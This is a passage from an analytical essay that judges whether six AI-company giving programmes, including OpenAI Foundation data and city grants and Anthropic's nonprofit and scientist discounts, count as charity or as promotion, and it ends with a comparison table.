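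OpenAI may also benefit from the data. Mahajan and Trefethen expect many advances in medicine to come from pairing new AI models with more data, and OpenAI sells such models. The announcement concerns researchers in general, so it is an inference that the company will use these datasets. Even if it does, the gift still looks charitable. Under the hospital rules, research counts when the public gets the results, and OpenAI's rivals would get these results at the same time as OpenAI. The announcement itself offers a precedent. AlphaFold2, the model that transformed protein structure prediction, learned from a public data bank, and Google DeepMind, which built the model, had not paid for most of those data.

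The judgment would change if OpenAI's staff could work with a dataset for a year before everyone else. The Foundation could remove that doubt by publishing the access terms in its grant agreements. Another possible problem is that CTD Commons may have to pay drug companies for files on drugs they have abandoned, which would send charitable money to their shareholders. It should therefore pay no more than the files are worth.

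The $125 million is a cash commitment, so it needs no adjustment for list price. But research grants usually pay out over several years, so the amount spent so far is probably much smaller. The Foundation's staff chose what to fund, favouring data that follow biology across several steps, data that are scarce and data they call direct. Patients would struggle to choose between molecular datasets, so it makes sense for experts to decide, though an outside scientific panel would be a useful check on a foundation so close to a company.

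This is the easiest of the six programmes to check, because it only requires finding out whether a researcher in Nairobi can download the tumour data.

### City services, and whose models they may use

The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation launched Cities Deliver, a $50 million programme, in October 2026. It will pay organisations to help city governments use "frontier AI" in public health, jobs and benefits, protection from environmental disasters, and residents' dealings with city hall. The programme grew out of a 2023 meeting held by Rockefeller and OpenAI, after which Rockefeller supported projects including dengue forecasting in Cali, Colombia, and a flood-alert system in Rio de Janeiro.

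The Rockefeller Foundation's *Cities Deliver* (2026) describes 24-month grants of $500,000 to $2 million. Recipients get half of the money at the start and half when they document a milestone midway. The projects must serve vulnerable or underserved communities, so the programme meets the test of need better than most. The funders' hope of reaching up to 100 million city residents is harder to take seriously, because that would be 50 cents each. By the Catholic Health Association's rule for media campaigns, a city should count the people who used a service, not everyone who lives where it was available.

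Nonprofit Brief's *Cities Deliver AI Grants* (2026) reports that, under the official rules, applicants don't have to use OpenAI's models and get no preference for doing so. The phrase "frontier AI" could suggest otherwise, since OpenAI is one of a few companies that make the most capable models. Applicants do have to make meaningful use of recent generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, so a dengue forecast that relies only on older statistical methods would not qualify, however well it worked.

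A gift with that condition isn't fully product-neutral, because the recipient can't choose to use no AI. Another funder, Humanity AI (2026), opened a $10 million call for American nonprofits a month earlier. Among projects where AI models are central to the work, it gives priority to those that use open models, which anyone can download and run. Its director said she wanted to see what a better future looks like, "with AI or without it".

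Several other rules limit private gain. RF Catalytic Capital, an affiliate of the Rockefeller Foundation, awards the grants and sets their size. For-profit companies can apply, but they can't charge a markup, and any commercial benefit must be incidental to a separate charitable purpose. Grantees must release new software under open licences, so a second city could copy a tool and swap in another company's model. These rules resemble the separation that the federal inspector general wanted between drug makers and the charities they funded, though less closely than they would if the OpenAI Foundation had no say in picking winners.

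City governments also have a say, because each participating city must provide a letter confirming its interest in the project, signed by an official with authority over the service. That is better than a funder choosing alone, but an official's signature is not evidence of what residents want.

In September 2026, a month before the grant programme's launch, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced that US state and local governments could have its software without the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, and could pay half price for usage. An American city that has taken up the offer will find it cheaper and simpler to build on OpenAI's models. The two announcements may be unrelated, but the discount could steer some projects towards OpenAI even if no rule in the grant programme does.

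No grant had started by early December 2026. The planned grants run from May 2027 to April 2029, so almost the only cost so far is running the competition.

### AI training for young people in Britain

OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would give £1 million to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, for AI skills training. OpenAI says it aims to help up to 25,000 young people over 18 months, with priority for those who are not in education, employment or training. The company is the donor this time, so the gift doesn't use the Foundation's charitable assets.

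The grant works out at £40 for each young person. For a group of 20, that would pay for one day with a trainer who charges £800 a day. The training may well be worth having, but £1 million can't be the whole cost of giving 25,000 people a recognised qualification, so the Trust must be relying on other money or on online lessons. *OpenAI commits £1 million to The King's Trust to build AI skills* (Lake, 2026) notes that Google.org, Google's charitable arm, has reportedly given the same charity £1.2 million for AI skills. If the two grants support some of the same young people, both companies could claim credit for helping them.

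The group plainly has needs, but the evidence that it needs AI training is weaker. Lake cites an Open University survey in which 68 percent of 1,000 young people outside work and education were willing to train to improve their job prospects. This finding is about training in general, and many of them might have preferred driving lessons to AI training.

Whether the course is promotional depends on what it teaches. The Trust is consulting employers, AI specialists and young people about which skills to include, but neither it nor OpenAI has yet named the qualifications or said how the Trust will spend the money. Google's grant makes a course built around ChatGPT less likely, because a charity funded by both companies has reason not to favour either, but this is also an inference.

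OpenAI's spokesman for the gift was its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and the company filed the announcement under "Global Affairs". Alan Milburn, who was leading an independent review of young people and work, welcomed the partnership shortly before his final report. These details suggest that OpenAI values the gift partly because it improves the company's standing with British policymakers. A hospital that gave money for that reason would have trouble reporting it. But the motive does not make the training worse, and the Trust seems to control the content.

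At the moment, "up to 25,000" is a maximum target. Once the programme is under way, the numbers of people who start, who earn a qualification and who are in work a year later would show whether it worked.

### Discounted Claude for nonprofits

Anthropic offers nonprofits up to 75 percent off the Team and Enterprise subscription plans for its chatbot, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Nonprofits*, the package also includes a free course on using AI and connections to software that many charities already use, such as Blackbaud's. Anthropic does not put a dollar value on the programme as a whole, and it sets the prices to which the discount applies.

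Anthropic advertises a discount of up to 75 percent for nonprofits, which is more restrained than announcing $100 million of credits at list price but doesn't show what the programme costs. For every $100 of subscriptions at list price, a nonprofit with the full discount pays $25. If serving those subscriptions costs between 25 and 60 percent of list price, the rough range that published figures support for AI companies, Anthropic's net cost is between nothing and $35. "Up to" also means that some nonprofits may get a smaller discount. If serving costs 60 percent of list price, Anthropic would lose nothing on a discount of 40 percent or less, and if serving costs 25 percent, it would profit on any discount below 75 percent.

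The smallest charities do worst. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for nonprofits* directs organisations with fewer than five employees to Claude Pro, an individual plan that costs $20 a month. Idealist Consulting, a firm that advises nonprofits, says prices for eligible organisations start at $8 a month, presumably for each user. At those prices, a charity with five staff would pay $40 a month and one with three staff would pay $60. The plans are not identical, but a programme based on need would not charge the smaller charity more.

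This is a product-tied gift, and several features help Anthropic as well as the charity. Once a fundraising database is connected to Claude, moving to a rival takes effort. Nonprofits also appear in Anthropic's marketing. On the sales page *Accelerate the work that matters most*, the chief executive of SkillUp, a nonprofit, praises Anthropic's coding tool and says his organisation is building systems that would take an ordinary company more than 20 engineers. The praise may be deserved, but Anthropic selected it, and a satisfied nonprofit is good advertising to other buyers.

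In the programme's favour, Anthropic does not train on data from these accounts by default, which answers one of the doubts about AI gifts. A deep discount to a food bank, if it takes the price below cost, also resembles the sewing-machine maker's discounts to churches and hospitals, which the court accepted as charitable.

Anthropic designed the programme and says it learned what works from its existing nonprofit partners, which are the least able to explain why other charities don't use Claude. An outsider can check the price and the data terms, but not the cost, the number of nonprofits that signed up or the average discount they received.

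### Offers to scientists and teachers

Anthropic also sells a discounted plan to scientists. It calls the offer a "Promotion" in the plan's terms, which goes a long way towards showing that it is marketing. The plan is open to the first 10,000 verified scientists, with a limit of one per laboratory, and Anthropic decides at its sole discretion who is eligible. Scientists must supply a payment method. Under the terms, the offer has "no cash value". That is a stock phrase in retail promotions, but it would look odd for a company that uses it to later report the discount as a donation at list price.

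The offer looks like an ordinary academic discount. Rich laboratories can get it as easily as poor ones, and although research benefits the public, the discount doesn't require scientists to publish.

According to Anthropic's help page for research groups, groups already on an earlier discounted plan moved automatically to new pricing for charges after 27 August 2026, and their administrators would get an email. Anthropic set the new price and already had the means to collect it, whether a group's bill rose or fell.

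Free plans for schoolteachers raise the same issue on a larger scale. In November 2025 OpenAI launched a free version of ChatGPT for verified American schoolteachers, to run until June 2027. It is useful to teachers with large classes and small budgets. By then, some will have spent a year and a half building lessons around it, and their school districts would probably pay to keep using it. If OpenAI committed now to a low price after June 2027, or kept the service free for schools in poor areas, it could remove much of the suspicion that the free plan is meant to win paying customers.

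### The six programmes side by side

The judgments marked "inferred" rest on reasoning from the published terms, because the givers have not disclosed the facts that would settle them.

| Programme | Meets a need? | Promotional? | Cost to the giver | Who chose? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund | Mostly | Slightly (inferred) | $100 million in cash over two rounds | The Foundation, on its commission's advice | Payments yes, results hardly |
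| Public Data for Health | Yes | Slightly, if OpenAI gets no early access (inferred) | Over $125 million committed | The Foundation's staff | Yes, once the data are out |
| Cities Deliver | Yes | Unclear | Up to $50 million, shared by two foundations | A Rockefeller affiliate, with cities' consent | Partly |
| King's Trust training | Probably | Unclear until the syllabus appears | £1 million in cash, plus expertise | The Trust, after consulting employers and young people (inferred) | Not yet |
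| Claude for Nonprofits | Partly | Partly | Between nothing and 35 percent of list price (inferred) | Anthropic | Price only |
| Claude for scientists | Partly | Yes | Possibly nothing (inferred) | Anthropic | Price only |

The cash programmes do better on the tests than the discounted ones, mainly because recipients can spend cash with any supplier and its value is clear. The difference is partly due to who the donors are. A charity like the OpenAI Foundation can give only the money it raises by selling shares, while an AI company's cheapest gift is its own product.

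### Are the city grants promotional?

This cell is hard to judge because the programme's rules are good but it is unclear what will happen after the grants end. The funders want successful projects to find long-term funding, such as city budgets. If a benefits helpline runs on a particular company's model, a city that takes over the helpline will start paying that company.

Suppose the programme funds 40 projects, 30 of them build on OpenAI's models, and each of those 30 cities later spends $200,000 a year on the models. OpenAI would gain $6 million a year in sales. At that rate, sales would take more than eight years to reach $50 million, so a company spending its own money would find this a poor way to win customers. Here, though, the two foundations bear the cost, and shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation own about 74 percent of the company that makes the sales.

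RF Catalytic Capital could settle the matter by publishing which company supplied each project's model and how much the project paid that company. Readers could then compare OpenAI's share of these projects with its share of similar projects supported by other funders. If OpenAI supplied three-quarters of these projects and a third of the others, the "no preference" rule would not have been enough. If the shares were about equal, the suspicion would be gone. The figures would be available by the middle of the grants, when recipients must document their progress to receive the second half of their money.

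### What does a nonprofit's Claude subscription cost Anthropic?

Whether the Claude discount is a gift depends on how much it costs to provide. The estimate of nothing to $35 for each $100 comes from figures for whole companies, and nonprofits may use Claude quite differently. A small charity whose staff open it twice a week costs little to serve, but a large one that runs software agents all day could cost more to serve than it would pay even at full price.

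To show whether its nonprofit programme gives anything away, Anthropic would only have to publish the average cost of serving a nonprofit user and the average price that user pays. If the cost were $12 a month and the price $8, the programme would give away $4 a month per user, or $4.8 million a year for 100,000 users. If the cost were $6 at the same price, the programme would make a profit of $2 a month per user and be charitable only in name.
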